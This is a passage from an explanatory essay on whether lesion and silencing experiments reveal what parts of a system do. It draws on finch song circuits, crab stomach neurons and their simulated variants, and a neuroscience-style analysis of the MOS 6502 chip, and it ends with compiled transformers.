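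Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC recovered through homeostatic regulation, the tendency of neurons to adjust their own sensitivity until they are about as active as usual. They tested whether this could work in a simple model of HVC. The model has 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15, and every neuron in a group excites every neuron in the next. Activity therefore runs down the chain like a row of falling dominoes, and the time it takes corresponds to one motif. The voltage V of each neuron follows

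C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I_chain + I_Nif + noise

where C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g measures how quickly charge leaks away, and V₀ is the voltage to which the leak returns it, −60 millivolts. I_chain is the current from the previous group and I_Nif the current from Nif. When V reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a burst of four pulses.

The input from Nif is small. Acting alone and held at its average value, it raises V to I_Nif/g above V₀, where the leak balances it. With the model's values, the rise is 97 nanoamperes divided by 0.1 millisiemens (both per square centimetre of membrane), or about 1 millivolt. The neuron needs 10 millivolts to fire, and most of that comes from the previous group.

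But a small shortfall can grow along a chain. Without Nif, some neurons in a group fall just short of the threshold for firing. The next group then receives less current, so more of its neurons fail to fire. In the simulations, activity slowed and often stopped before the end of the chain.

The homeostatic rule lowers a neuron's threshold by one microvolt (a thousandth of a millivolt) after each simulated song in which the neuron doesn't fire, and raises it by the same amount if the neuron fires too much. After 500 songs without firing, the threshold is half a millivolt lower, which is about half of what Nif used to supply. Over several thousand simulated songs, activity began to reach the end of the chain again and returned to its old speed. Two other rules, which adjusted the leak or the strength of the connections, gave similar results.

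The model predicts that birds without Nif will break off their motifs and sing too slowly, and that both problems will fade. This roughly matches what happened in real birds. After one-sided lesions, they completed fewer motifs on the first day only, but their song remained slow for four days. After two-sided lesions, it was still slow on the seventh day, the last one measured. So when the song sounded normal on the second day, its syllables were right but it was still too slow.

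The model fits the birds less well in one respect, because its neurons adjust only after a simulated song, whereas the birds with two-sided lesions recovered most of their song before they first sang after the lesions. Background activity or activity during sleep might drive the adjustment in a real bird, but the model includes neither. Otchy and colleagues say they cannot exclude other mechanisms.

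### Permissive and instructive parts

Neurologists use the term diaschisis for a drop in one brain area's activity after damage to another. Constantin von Monakow named it in 1914 while trying to explain symptoms that the location of a patient's lesion couldn't account for. For example, a stroke in one half of the cerebral cortex can reduce activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which the stroke has not damaged. Stroke patients often regain some movement within days or weeks, and some of this recovery doesn't depend on rehabilitation. Otchy and colleagues suggest that homeostatic regulation contributes to it. If so, a patient's early symptoms come partly from disturbances in undamaged areas, as the rats' failures did under the drug.

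They borrow a distinction from genetics to describe two ways an area can contribute to a behaviour. A *permissive* area must be active for the behaviour to occur but supplies none of the information the behaviour needs, just as a theatre's lighting must work for a play to go on but contains none of the script. An *instructive* area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system doesn't have.

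If the homeostatic explanation is right, the order of the song's syllables must have been stored outside Nif all along. A neuron that lowers its threshold is responding only to its own lack of activity, and this adjustment doesn't specify which syllable follows which. If the birds instead recovered by relearning the song with other neurons, the recovery would reveal little about where the song used to be stored.

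Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif is permissive for adult song and motor cortex for the learned lever skill. The label describes an area's role in a particular behaviour, not the area in general. Rats without motor cortex can't learn the lever skill, and young finches need signals from Nif to learn their song by imitation.

The lesions show that the rest of the brain has enough information to perform the skills without these areas. They don't quite establish that the areas supply no information in an intact animal. Motor cortex and some deeper structure might both store the timing of the presses, as in the hypothetical brain where either of two areas is enough for a task. Motor cortex would then not be instructive by the definition above, because its information would be available elsewhere, but it might still contribute to every press. Otchy and colleagues go further and suggest that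 these areas can influence the skills but do not do so at all under normal conditions. Supporting that would require evidence from the intact animal, such as how the presses vary with activity in motor cortex.

Ölveczky told Scientific American that manipulating a circuit with light can show that it is able to perform a function without showing that it normally does. In the same article, Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds at Duke University, advised particular caution when researchers use temporary methods to map an entirely new circuit. Decades of earlier work on the finch allowed researchers to recognise the muscimol result as misleading. A laboratory with only that result would have had little reason to doubt that Nif produces song.

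### Does the thalamus start every syllable?

If Nif does not store the order of the song, HVC is the obvious candidate. Most neurons that carry HVC's commands towards the vocal muscles fire one brief burst per motif, always at the same moment, and together their bursts cover the whole song. But the sequence could originate outside HVC, which also receives signals from Uva, a small part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to other regions. *Rhythmic syllable-related activity in a songbird motor thalamic nucleus* compares the timing of the two areas. Uva's activity peaks about 20 milliseconds before a syllable begins, and HVC's bursts are densest about 18 milliseconds before. This order would be expected if Uva triggered each new stretch of activity in HVC, but the 2-millisecond gap is no larger than the uncertainty in each measurement.

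Moll, Kranz and colleagues (2023), in *Thalamus drives vocal onsets in the zebra finch courtship song*, applied brief electrical pulses to Uva while birds sang. If HVC depends on Uva from moment to moment, the pulses should stop the song at any point. If Uva only starts each syllable, the bird should finish the current syllable and then stop. In all four birds, the song usually stopped at the end of a syllable. Similar pulses to HVC itself stopped the song at any point.

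Moll and colleagues also found that stimulating Uva activated only 16 percent of the 251 HVC premotor neurons they examined. During song, these neurons tended to fire about 25 milliseconds before a sound began, which is roughly how long a command from HVC takes to produce sound. They call these neurons "starter cells" and conclude that the thalamus starts each syllable by activating them. If they are right, Uva is instructive, or at least needed several times in each motif.

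Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, that HVC can complete a motif alone once the motif has started. The study appeared as a preprint, and *Nature* has since published it. UT Southwestern announced the study in January 2026 in *Birds’ songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech*.

They suspected an off-target effect in the earlier experiment, because electrical pulses excite every cell and fibre near the electrode. Uva sits among fibres that connect other brain regions, next to the tract that carries commands for song, and the tissue around it relays visual signals. A sudden strobe light makes a finch look up and stop singing at the end of a syllable. Moll and colleagues had argued that activity in the other song areas connected to Uva couldn't explain their result, because stimulating those areas interrupts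 a song after a fixed delay instead of at the end of a syllable, but this argument doesn't rule out the visual pathway.

Trusel and colleagues therefore used light to excite only the Uva neurons that project to HVC. The motif stopped in about 1 percent of trials. When they excited Uva together with the surrounding thalamus, the motif stopped in 91 percent of trials, at the ends of syllables. The birds also froze briefly and blinked, even when they weren't singing. The earlier result was similar enough that a startle response could plausibly explain it.

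Exciting a part is a poor test of whether the system needs it, so the experiments that reduced Uva's influence are better evidence. When light silenced Uva in the middle of a motif, the bird could still finish the motif but was less likely to follow it with another. In other birds, a toxin gradually blocked the signals from Uva to HVC. Over about two weeks, these birds had more and more trouble starting the motif, but when they did start it, they sang all its syllables accurately.

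Off-target effects are less of a worry here. A disturbance elsewhere can make an unnecessary part look necessary, as it did with Nif. It's much harder to see how such a disturbance could keep a song going that would otherwise have stopped. The main danger with a negative result like this is that the silencing failed, but the missing second motif indicates that it worked at least partly.

Lesions in and around Uva gave mixed results in 13 birds. Birds that lost virtually all of Uva and the tissue around it could no longer sing their motif, and neither could birds that lost mainly the surrounding tissue and only about 11 percent of Uva. A third group lost about 88 percent of Uva but kept the surrounding tissue. Within about a week, these birds could sing the whole motif, though they often failed to start it. The comparison suggests that earlier researchers may have attributed to Uva an effect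 of damage to the tissue around it. In Moll and colleagues' own lesion experiment, however, two birds with damage outside Uva kept their normal syllables, while six with damage to Uva lost them. No bird in the newer study lost all of Uva and nothing else, so a small remnant may have been enough to sustain the song.

### Can HVC sing alone?

HVC has three other main sources of excitatory input, including Nif. Trusel and colleagues almost completely destroyed all three, one after another in the same birds, along with a fourth area that belongs to a separate song-learning pathway. The song deteriorated briefly and then recovered, as it had after the loss of Nif alone.

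These experiments come close to testing HVC in isolation, but none removes every input at once. The birds that lost the other three inputs still had Uva, and the birds with a silenced Uva still had the other three. In each case, the remaining inputs might be enough to keep the chain going. HVC also receives a sparse input from RA, the next area on the way to the vocal muscles, which the study left in place. It is therefore safer to describe HVC as independent of each major input than as independent of all input.

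The researchers also interrupted the song by exciting neurons throughout HVC with flashes of light lasting 10 to 50 milliseconds. Six birds broke off the motif in 87 percent of trials, typically within 70 milliseconds, and often started again from the beginning, wherever in the song the flash had come. A flash in RA also stopped the song, but the birds restarted less often and took longer. If RA were part of the mechanism that generates the sequence, disturbing it should reset the song as quickly as disturbing HVC does. The slower restart suggests that RA passes on the sequence rather than producing it.

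HVC seems to work in a more complicated way than the chain in which every neuron does the same job. Some HVC neurons send their output to RA, others to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures involved in learning. Researchers had generally assumed that only the first type kept the song going. Trusel and colleagues found in brain slices that neurons of the second type often excite the first type directly but rarely excite each other. When they blocked the second type's signals with a toxin, birds increasingly broke off their motifs, within syllables and between them, and then often started again. Earlier studies had destroyed neurons of this type without affecting song, which Trusel and colleagues attribute to the circuit's tolerance of moderate losses.

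The starter cells are harder to dismiss than the interrupted syllables, because the birds in Moll and colleagues' recordings were singing undisturbed. But the researchers had identified these cells by stimulating Uva electrically, with the same risk of exciting something else. *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird*, a study from Trusel's laboratory, used light to activate only the fibres from Uva in brain slices. It found excitatory responses in 43 of 51 HVC neurons that project to RA, and the six of these that it tested for a direct connection from Uva all had one. Uva therefore probably contacts more than a small minority of these neurons. The two findings may still be compatible, because an input can reach nearly every neuron but be strong enough to make only a few fire.

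Sleeping birds provide further evidence for HVC's independence, some of it from the laboratory that proposed the starter cells. HVC replays parts of the song sequence during sleep. Elmaleh and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep replay reveals premotor circuit structure for a skilled behavior*, destroyed Uva in sleeping finches and found that some of the remaining replay continued across the boundary between syllables. *Model of the HVC neural network as a song motor* also cites sleep replay as evidence that connections within HVC contain enough information to run through the song. Silencing Uva during song is still the more direct test, because HVC might behave differently during sleep than during singing.

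On present evidence, HVC stores the order of the syllables and Uva helps to start the motif. But Uva stays active throughout the song, and Trusel and colleagues suggest that it may keep the two hemispheres synchronized. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres in mammals, so something else has to coordinate the left and right HVC.

### Restoring a plan from the other hemisphere

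In mice, the connection between the hemispheres can hide what a part does. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) trained mice to wait briefly before licking left or right. During the wait, activity in premotor cortex, which prepares movements, depends on which side the mouse is about to choose. The researchers used light to silence this area in one hemisphere during the wait. When they switched the light off, the activity for the planned movement quickly returned. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the difference between the left and right plans did not come back.

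This recovery is much too fast to come from the slow adjustment of thresholds proposed for HVC. Such an adjustment also couldn't restore the information about which way to lick, which the silenced hemisphere loses and then gets back from the other hemisphere. Later layers of a language model can also compensate at once for an ablated head, but the head itself stays silent.

Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum and found that each hemisphere could then maintain its planning activity without the other. Premotor cortex on either side can therefore hold the plan, so an experimenter who silenced only one side might wrongly conclude that the plan was stored elsewhere.

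## The crab stomach circuit: known neurons whose roles change

The finch and mouse experiments leave some doubt about which cells the experimenters affected and what those cells connect to. There is much less doubt about the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It contains only 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. Researchers can identify each type of neuron in every animal by the nerve through which it reaches particular muscles, and they know how the neurons connect. Yet some of these neurons change what they do without any damage to the circuit.

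The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs all the time, pumping and filtering food at the back of the stomach about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm moves three internal teeth that chew the food. Each cycle takes roughly 5 to 15 seconds, and the rhythm starts only when neurons elsewhere in the nervous system trigger it. The ganglion still produces both rhythms in a dish outside the animal, and they look much like those recorded in intact animals.

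### How the pyloric rhythm arises

In each pyloric cycle, three groups of neurons fire in turn. One AB neuron and two PD neurons fire together because direct electrical connections link them. The single LP neuron follows, and then several PY neurons. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) reports timings from 99 lobsters. On average, a cycle lasted 1.5 seconds, and after the PD neurons began firing, LP started at 0.8 seconds and the PY neurons at 1.1 seconds.

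The AB and PD neurons act as a pacemaker because they produce regular bursts without rhythmic input from the other cells. All the chemical synapses in this circuit (the junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another) are inhibitory, so the pacemaker's burst silences LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, each fires its own burst, called a rebound. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* attributes the timing of these bursts to the strength of the inhibition and the electrical properties of the cells.

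LP fires before PY partly because the pacemaker inhibits LP mostly through AB's fast-acting synapses and PY mostly through PD's slow-acting ones, so PY takes longer to recover. LP and PY also inhibit each other, and LP inhibits the pacemaker.

Tests of removal and isolation both support the pacemaker's role. When experimenters inject current to silence the two PD neurons, they also silence AB through the electrical connections, and the pyloric rhythm stops. When they cut the pacemaker off from the other cells, it keeps bursting.

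It is less clear how LP and PY behave in isolation. Prinz and colleagues report that they are silent or fire slowly without input from the rest of the circuit. But according to *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, it is widely accepted that most neurons in the ganglion burst chaotically when isolated, and that inhibition from the others makes their bursts regular. On either account, LP's regular burst depends on both LP and the rest of the circuit.

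### Neurons that join another rhythm

The two rhythms once seemed to come from separate circuits, with each neuron belonging to only one. Hooper and Moulins reported in 1989 that a neuron could switch from one circuit to another. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, every motor neuron of the gastric mill circuit except one can also fire in time with the pyloric rhythm. A diagram that sorts the neurons into a pyloric group and a gastric mill group is therefore accurate only under some conditions.

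The switches depend on neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons respond rather than only briefly exciting or inhibiting them. A modulator can alter the strength of a synapse. It can also alter a neuron's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles cross its membrane, and so determine whether the neuron stays silent, fires steadily or bursts. A neuron may therefore join a second rhythm because its synapses have strengthened and the second circuit now drives it, or because its membrane has changed and it now generates that rhythm itself.

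Fahoum and Blitz (2021), in *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity*, tested these explanations on the crab neuron LPG. LPG normally bursts only with the pyloric rhythm, because it is electrically connected to the pacemaker. When MCN5, a neuron outside the ganglion, releases the small molecule Gly1-SIFamide, LPG also produces long bursts in time with the gastric mill.

Adding Gly1-SIFamide to the dish did not fully reproduce this effect, because on its own it excites LP, which then inhibits LPG. MCN5 also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP. The researchers therefore killed LP by filling it with a dye and shining light on it for a few minutes, which spared the cells around it. They then blocked the remaining glutamate synapses with a drug and silenced the pacemaker with injected current. LPG lost its fast bursts but kept the slow ones. So the fast rhythm reaches LPG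 from the pacemaker, while LPG's own membrane produces the slow one when Gly1-SIFamide is present.

What LPG does in isolation therefore depends on whether Gly1-SIFamide is present. With Gly1-SIFamide, LPG can produce a slow rhythm when nothing else in the circuit drives it. Under ordinary conditions, it fires only with the pyloric rhythm. Someone who isolated LPG in plain saline and recorded no slow bursts would be wrong to conclude that the cell cannot produce them.

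The chewing rhythm may not always have the same source. In most of its well-studied versions, two neurons, LG and Int1, generate it by inhibiting each other, according to *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*. LPG usually pulls back the side teeth during chewing. Fahoum and Blitz suggest that the change in its membrane could let LPG help generate the slow chewing rhythm too.

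Removing the modulators also changes the circuit. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, cut off the ganglion's modulatory inputs and found that within 30 minutes the pyloric rhythm slowed and the neurons' relative timing shifted, and that these changes persisted. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* (2023) instead reports that the network recovers after a long period without modulators, much as HVC recovered in finches that had lost Nif. Whether or not the network recovers, isolating the ganglion changes its chemical state, so a neuron may have a different role in the dish than in the animal.

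### A circuit assembled for swallowing

Neurons change roles more drastically when a lobster swallows. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991) found in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks* that a modulatory signal could assemble a circuit for swallowing-like movements from neurons that normally worked in other circuits.

The signal comes from a pair of neurons named PS, which connect to the pyloric circuit, the gastric mill circuit and a third circuit that moves the oesophagus. PS is usually quiet in a dish, and when it fires rhythmically, it is usually because an experimenter stimulates it. It then breaks up the independent rhythms of all three circuits and draws some of their neurons into a new rhythm of its own.

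PS recruits only some of the neurons from the three circuits, and they produce a rhythm that none of the circuits produced before. *Dynamic construction of a neural-network from multiple pattern generators* (1994), a later study from the same group, therefore rejects the description of this as three circuits merging. PS also excites the neurons that open a valve between the oesophagus and the stomach, and sensory receptors in the valve can start PS bursting. The new rhythm therefore fits with the opening of the valve, so the researchers connect it with swallowing, though they studied it in isolated nervous tissue.

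In the terms Otchy and colleagues used for the rat and the finch, PS looks instructive for swallowing, because PS itself generates the rhythm. The neurons it recruits still have to carry out the movements, and they may be the same ones that an earlier experiment correctly linked to chewing.

The circuits' boundaries also change over a lobster's life. Le Feuvre, Fénelon and Meyrand (1999), in *Central inputs mask multiple adult neural networks within a single embryonic network*, describe how the neurons first form a single network with one rhythm and later divide into the adult circuits. They think the adult networks are already present in the embryo, hidden by signals from elsewhere in the nervous system.

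### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Switching shows that one set of neurons can produce several behaviours. Prinz and colleagues investigated whether circuits with very different properties can produce the same behaviour. They simulated a simplified pyloric circuit with three model neurons, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY cells.

The researchers had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different numbers of ion channels, which gives 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of neurons. Seven synapses connected the neurons, with strengths from zero to 100 nanosiemens, a unit for how easily current flows. At the top of this range, a synapse almost completely controls the voltage of the receiving cell. Four synapses had five possible strengths and the three onto PY had six, which gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. The researchers simulated all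 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

Twenty percent of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order, a rhythm that Prinz and colleagues call pyloric-like. Among the rest, some had a neuron that stayed silent or fired without pause, and others had irregular bursts or a PY neuron that fired before LP.

A stricter test then required 15 features of a circuit's rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, to be within two standard deviations of the average for the 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total. They still included all 150 combinations of neurons and every tested strength of every synapse except the one from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits.

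Even two standard deviations might allow noticeably different rhythms, so the researchers picked one circuit with a medium period and searched for others that differed from it by less than 10 percent on all 15 features. They found 633, and most of the synapses in this group still varied over the full range. Repeating the search with a fast circuit and a slow one gave similar results.

### What a synapse's strength means

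These results make it hard to interpret the strength of a synapse by itself. The model's equation for the current through a synapse helps to explain why:

I = g × s × (V − E)

Here g is the strength of the synapse, and s is how far the sending neuron has activated it, from 0 to 1. V is the receiving neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage at which no current flows, −70 millivolts for the fast synapses. Suppose a fully active synapse has a strength of 30 nanosiemens. If the receiving neuron is at −50 millivolts, the current is 30 × 20 = 600 picoamperes. At −60 millivolts it is 300, and at −70 it is zero, though the synapse hasn't changed.

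The same current can also have different effects. After strong inhibition, one model LP neuron fired a rebound burst that ended by itself, while another kept firing until the pacemaker inhibited it again. So what a synapse of 30 nanosiemens contributes to the rhythm depends on the neurons at both ends and the other synapses that act on them.

Averaging measurements from many animals, as researchers usually do, can produce a "typical" circuit that no animal has and that wouldn't work. For example, a circuit might work only if the strengths of two connections multiply to 100. If one animal has strengths of 1 and 100, and another has 100 and 1, both circuits work. But the average strength of each connection is 50.5, and multiplying those averages gives about 2,550.

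The effect of removing a synapse can also differ between circuits. Some of the successful model circuits had a synapse of zero strength, so deleting it would change nothing, but deleting the same synapse from another successful circuit might stop the rhythm. A synapse may also be useful even if some circuits work without it. Prinz and colleagues point out that seemingly redundant synapses can keep a rhythm regular when the individual neurons are chaotic, which none of their model neurons were.

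Not every part of the models is interchangeable, however. The synapse from LP to PY nearly always had to be weak, and it is weak in real animals too. The pacemaker largely set the speed, since the fast, medium and slow groups used different pacemaker models. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) found that the rhythm in models of this circuit tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. A single measured property can therefore be informative if the behaviour constrains it tightly, but an experimenter has to find out which properties those are.

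Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues review the experimental evidence in *Models wagging the dog* and consider it still open whether real animals vary as much as the models. They doubt that a database of simulated circuits is an adequate way to settle the question, which is reasonable because the simulations show which circuits could work but not which ones lobsters grow. Prinz and colleagues also tested each circuit in a single chemical state, and they concede that fewer might pass if the circuits had to work under many modulators, as a real ganglion does.

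Earlier measurements in animals, cited by Prinz and colleagues, found severalfold differences in the ion channels of the same identified neuron in different individuals. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) report from experiments that synapses can compensate for differences in how easily neurons fire. These findings make considerable variation between animals likely, but they don't establish that it covers the hundredfold range of the simulations.

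### What a wiring diagram leaves out

All the model circuits had the same wiring diagram, apart from the synapses set to zero, but four out of five failed to produce bursts in the right order. The diagram alone therefore doesn't determine whether a circuit produces the right order. The proportion that failed depends on which synaptic strengths and neurons the researchers chose to simulate, so it isn't the chance that a real circuit would fail.

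In 1986, researchers mapped the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The diagram has helped biologists make many discoveries about how the worm senses, moves and feeds. However, according to the Simons Foundation (2022), the diagram alone is not enough to explain the worm's more complex behaviour. Researchers have begun to combine connectomes with large recordings of neural activity in worms, flies and mice.

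Bargmann and Marder (2013) compare the worm with the crab in *From the connectome to brain function*. They emphasise that one also needs to know how individual neurons behave over time, how modulators change them, and whether parallel pathways can do the same work. *Beyond the connectome* (2012) points out that modulators can change which neurons take part in a circuit while the anatomical connections stay in place.

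The wiring still matters. The explanation of the pyloric rhythm starts from the fact that the pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, and it would fail if those synapses excited them. The wiring limits what the circuit can do, and the state of the neurons and synapses determines which of those things it does.

### Definite roles within one state

Researchers can often say when neurons in this ganglion change roles and what their new roles are, which makes the changes less of a problem for explanation. LPG follows the pacemaker under ordinary conditions, and with Gly1-SIFamide it can also generate slow bursts. Both claims are specific enough to test, and Fahoum and Blitz did so by silencing particular cells.

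*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) examines how the pyloric rhythm speeds up and slows down during the chewing rhythm that Gly1-SIFamide produces. Both changes require LPG, so LPG helps coordinate the two rhythms in this state, even though it normally takes part in only one of them.

A description of a neuron's role has to include the conditions under which it holds. "LPG is a pyloric neuron" is false as a general statement, but an experimenter can check whether "LPG bursts with the pyloric rhythm unless Gly1-SIFamide is present and LP is silent." Philosophers who call themselves contextualists defend such descriptions. The list of conditions may be long. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* reports that blood from both fed and unfed crabs slows the pyloric rhythm, so an account based only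 on a ganglion in clean saline will miss some conditions.

### Warming the circuit

A change in temperature makes such descriptions harder to sustain because it affects nearly every part at once. Crabs cannot regulate their body temperature, and warming speeds up some processes in their neurons more than others. A process's Q10 is the factor by which it speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. If the temperature rises by 15°C, a process with a Q10 of 2 becomes 2¹·⁵ ≈ 2.8 times as fast, while one with a Q10 of 1.5 becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Two such processes that balance each other in the cold will no longer do so in the warmth.

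Yet *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reports that the pyloric rhythm persists over a 15°C range. It becomes two to three times as fast, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and at the same points in the cycle. This again depends on the combination of the circuit's properties. To reproduce it in a model, the researchers had to find suitable values for 31 channel and synapse strengths and 24 Q10s. They used an optimisation method because, they say, random search would almost never find such values.

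Circuits that behave alike at one temperature can fail for different reasons at a higher one. *Neuromodulator-induced temperature robustness in a motor pattern* compares three species whose gastric mill rhythm stops in the heat. In *Cancer borealis*, raising a neuron's input resistance (how much its voltage changes for a given current) restored the rhythm. In a related crab, *Cancer magister*, this worked in only about half of the animals, so something else must have contributed to the failure in the rest. A neuropeptide restored the rhythm in all three species, so a treatment that works in every species is weak evidence that the same part failed in each.

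Most of these studies use nerve activity to assess the circuit, but the stomach moves only if its muscles contract. *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*, a June 2026 preprint by Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues, reports recordings from nerve and muscle together as the crab's pyloric system was warmed. The contractions weakened and failed first, while the nerve rhythm continued. A high dose of potassium could still make the muscle contract, so its contractile machinery was working.

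The researchers then stimulated the warm muscle at fixed rates. It contracted weakly at the slow rate typical of a cold animal, but recovered some of its strength at the faster rate typical of a warm one. The faster rhythm therefore partly makes up for the weakening caused by warming. Someone who recorded only from the ganglion might regard it as a failure to hold the speed steady.

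## A game console chip and toy networks: testing the methods where the answer is known

Biologists know which neurons the crab's stomach circuit contains, but they have to find out by experiment what each one does. Engineers already know what each part of a computer chip does because they designed it. Someone who applies a neuroscientist's methods to a chip can therefore check whether the results are correct.

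Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari game console. An earlier project had removed the chip's casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

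The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For example, it may add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. An adder does the addition, using circuits that each add one binary digit. These circuits are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead to an account of this kind.

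### The Donkey Kong transistor

They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. There were also 200 transistors whose loss stopped two games, and 186 whose loss stopped only one.

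No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program might use. But by the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor is a Donkey Kong transistor if disabling it stops only Donkey Kong. It even forms a double dissociation with a transistor whose loss stops only Space Invaders.

An invented case shows how losing such a transistor could stop only one game. Suppose the transistor passes on the carry when the adder adds 1 and 1 in the fourth binary digit, as in 8 + 8. Suppose also that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong does this sum before its first frame. Without the carry, the chip fetches Donkey Kong's next instruction from the wrong place, and the game crashes. If the programmers of Space Invaders had arranged their data differently, losing the same transistor might have stopped that game too. The label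 "Donkey Kong transistor" therefore depends on how three programs were written, and it wouldn't help predict whether a fourth game would start without the transistor.

The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may also include some that the games need. The test ended at the first frame, so it would miss a transistor that matters only when the player jumps. A transistor stuck on also differs from a missing one because it can send a false signal to the rest of the chip, so forcing the transistors off might have given different totals. A badly chosen replacement value can have a similar effect when a researcher ablates an attention head.

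The chip cannot adapt to damage, so the false functions don't come from the kind of recovery seen in the finches. They don't come from changes in the parts either. Unlike a crab neuron, which can acquire new properties when its chemical surroundings change, a transistor follows the same rule in every game. But its importance to the behaviour varies with the program.

### Gregory's radio

Decades earlier, the psychologist Richard Gregory made a related argument about radios. A radio may howl when someone removes a component, but this doesn't mean the component's job was to suppress howling. In an interview with Web of Stories, Gregory explains that removing a part leaves a different system, and the remaining parts work differently because their surroundings have changed. He thinks neurologists make this mistake when they conclude that a damaged brain area used to prevent the patient's symptom.

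Gregory's argument is about how removing a part changes the rest of the system. The Donkey Kong transistor adds another difficulty. In the invented case, the game does need the transistor's carry, but it is a mistake to name the transistor's function after the game. An experimenter could make this mistake even if everything else on the chip stayed the same.

Gregory accepts localisation in very broad terms, such as assigning vision to one brain region and planning to another. But he objects to working out what each piece does from the effects of removing it, and he expects similar trouble with brain imaging, which shows where activity increases.

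### Recording from the chip

Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity, counting each switch from off to on as the equivalent of a neuron's pulse. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, as many visual neurons do, but none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting the brightness. They suspect that both the brightness and the transistors' activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

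Correlations between transistors were no easier to interpret. A model that assumed 64 transistors worked independently failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together, even though most pairs were only very weakly correlated. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in groups of neurons and often hope that it will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with only one kind of transistor and very simple interactions.

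Another analysis used Granger causality to look for influences between regions of the chip. This method tests whether the past activity of region X improves a forecast of region Y that already uses Y's own past. It correctly detected that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent operations, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of sums. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder, although decoding doesn't involve any.

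In their most successful analysis, Jonas and Kording searched for six patterns that would together account for most of the activity of all 3,510 transistors. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. They say this gives little insight into how the processor handles information. This seems too harsh, since a person who didn't know the chip had a clock would have learned something important. However, Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a neuroscientist has no such list for the brain.

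### Whether whole games are a fair test

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a whole game is a poor choice of behaviour for testing lesions. Starting a game involves many different operations, so a failure to start is little evidence of which one went wrong. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation.

Suppose the chip only added pairs of numbers. An experimenter could then vary the numbers and find that disabling one transistor causes errors only in sums with a carry from the fourth digit. "Passes on the carry from the fourth digit" describes the transistor much better than "needed for Donkey Kong", because it predicts errors in sums that nobody has tested yet and in any program that uses those sums.

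Single transistors may also be the wrong parts to study. The chip has real modules, such as the registers and the adder, and each occupies a known area. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But they think understanding a function takes more than locating it. They want to know how a module's outputs depend on its inputs, ideally well enough to replace the module with an artificial one.

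These replies weaken the conclusion that the methods would fail on any well-chosen task, but a researcher can choose a task that isolates addition only if they already suspect that the system adds. Jonas and Kording say that knowing about adders would have allowed them to search for one. Their experiment is therefore best seen as a test of what researchers can learn from these methods without a good hypothesis about the operations involved. Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalising to brains, whose neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs.

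### Building transformers with a known circuit

Researchers can build test cases that are closer to language models. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a program written in readable code into the weights of a transformer (the numbers that determine what it computes), so the programmer knows what each part of the transformer does. These transformers are less realistic because the compiler can express only some computations and uses the network inefficiently. The developers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model with it.

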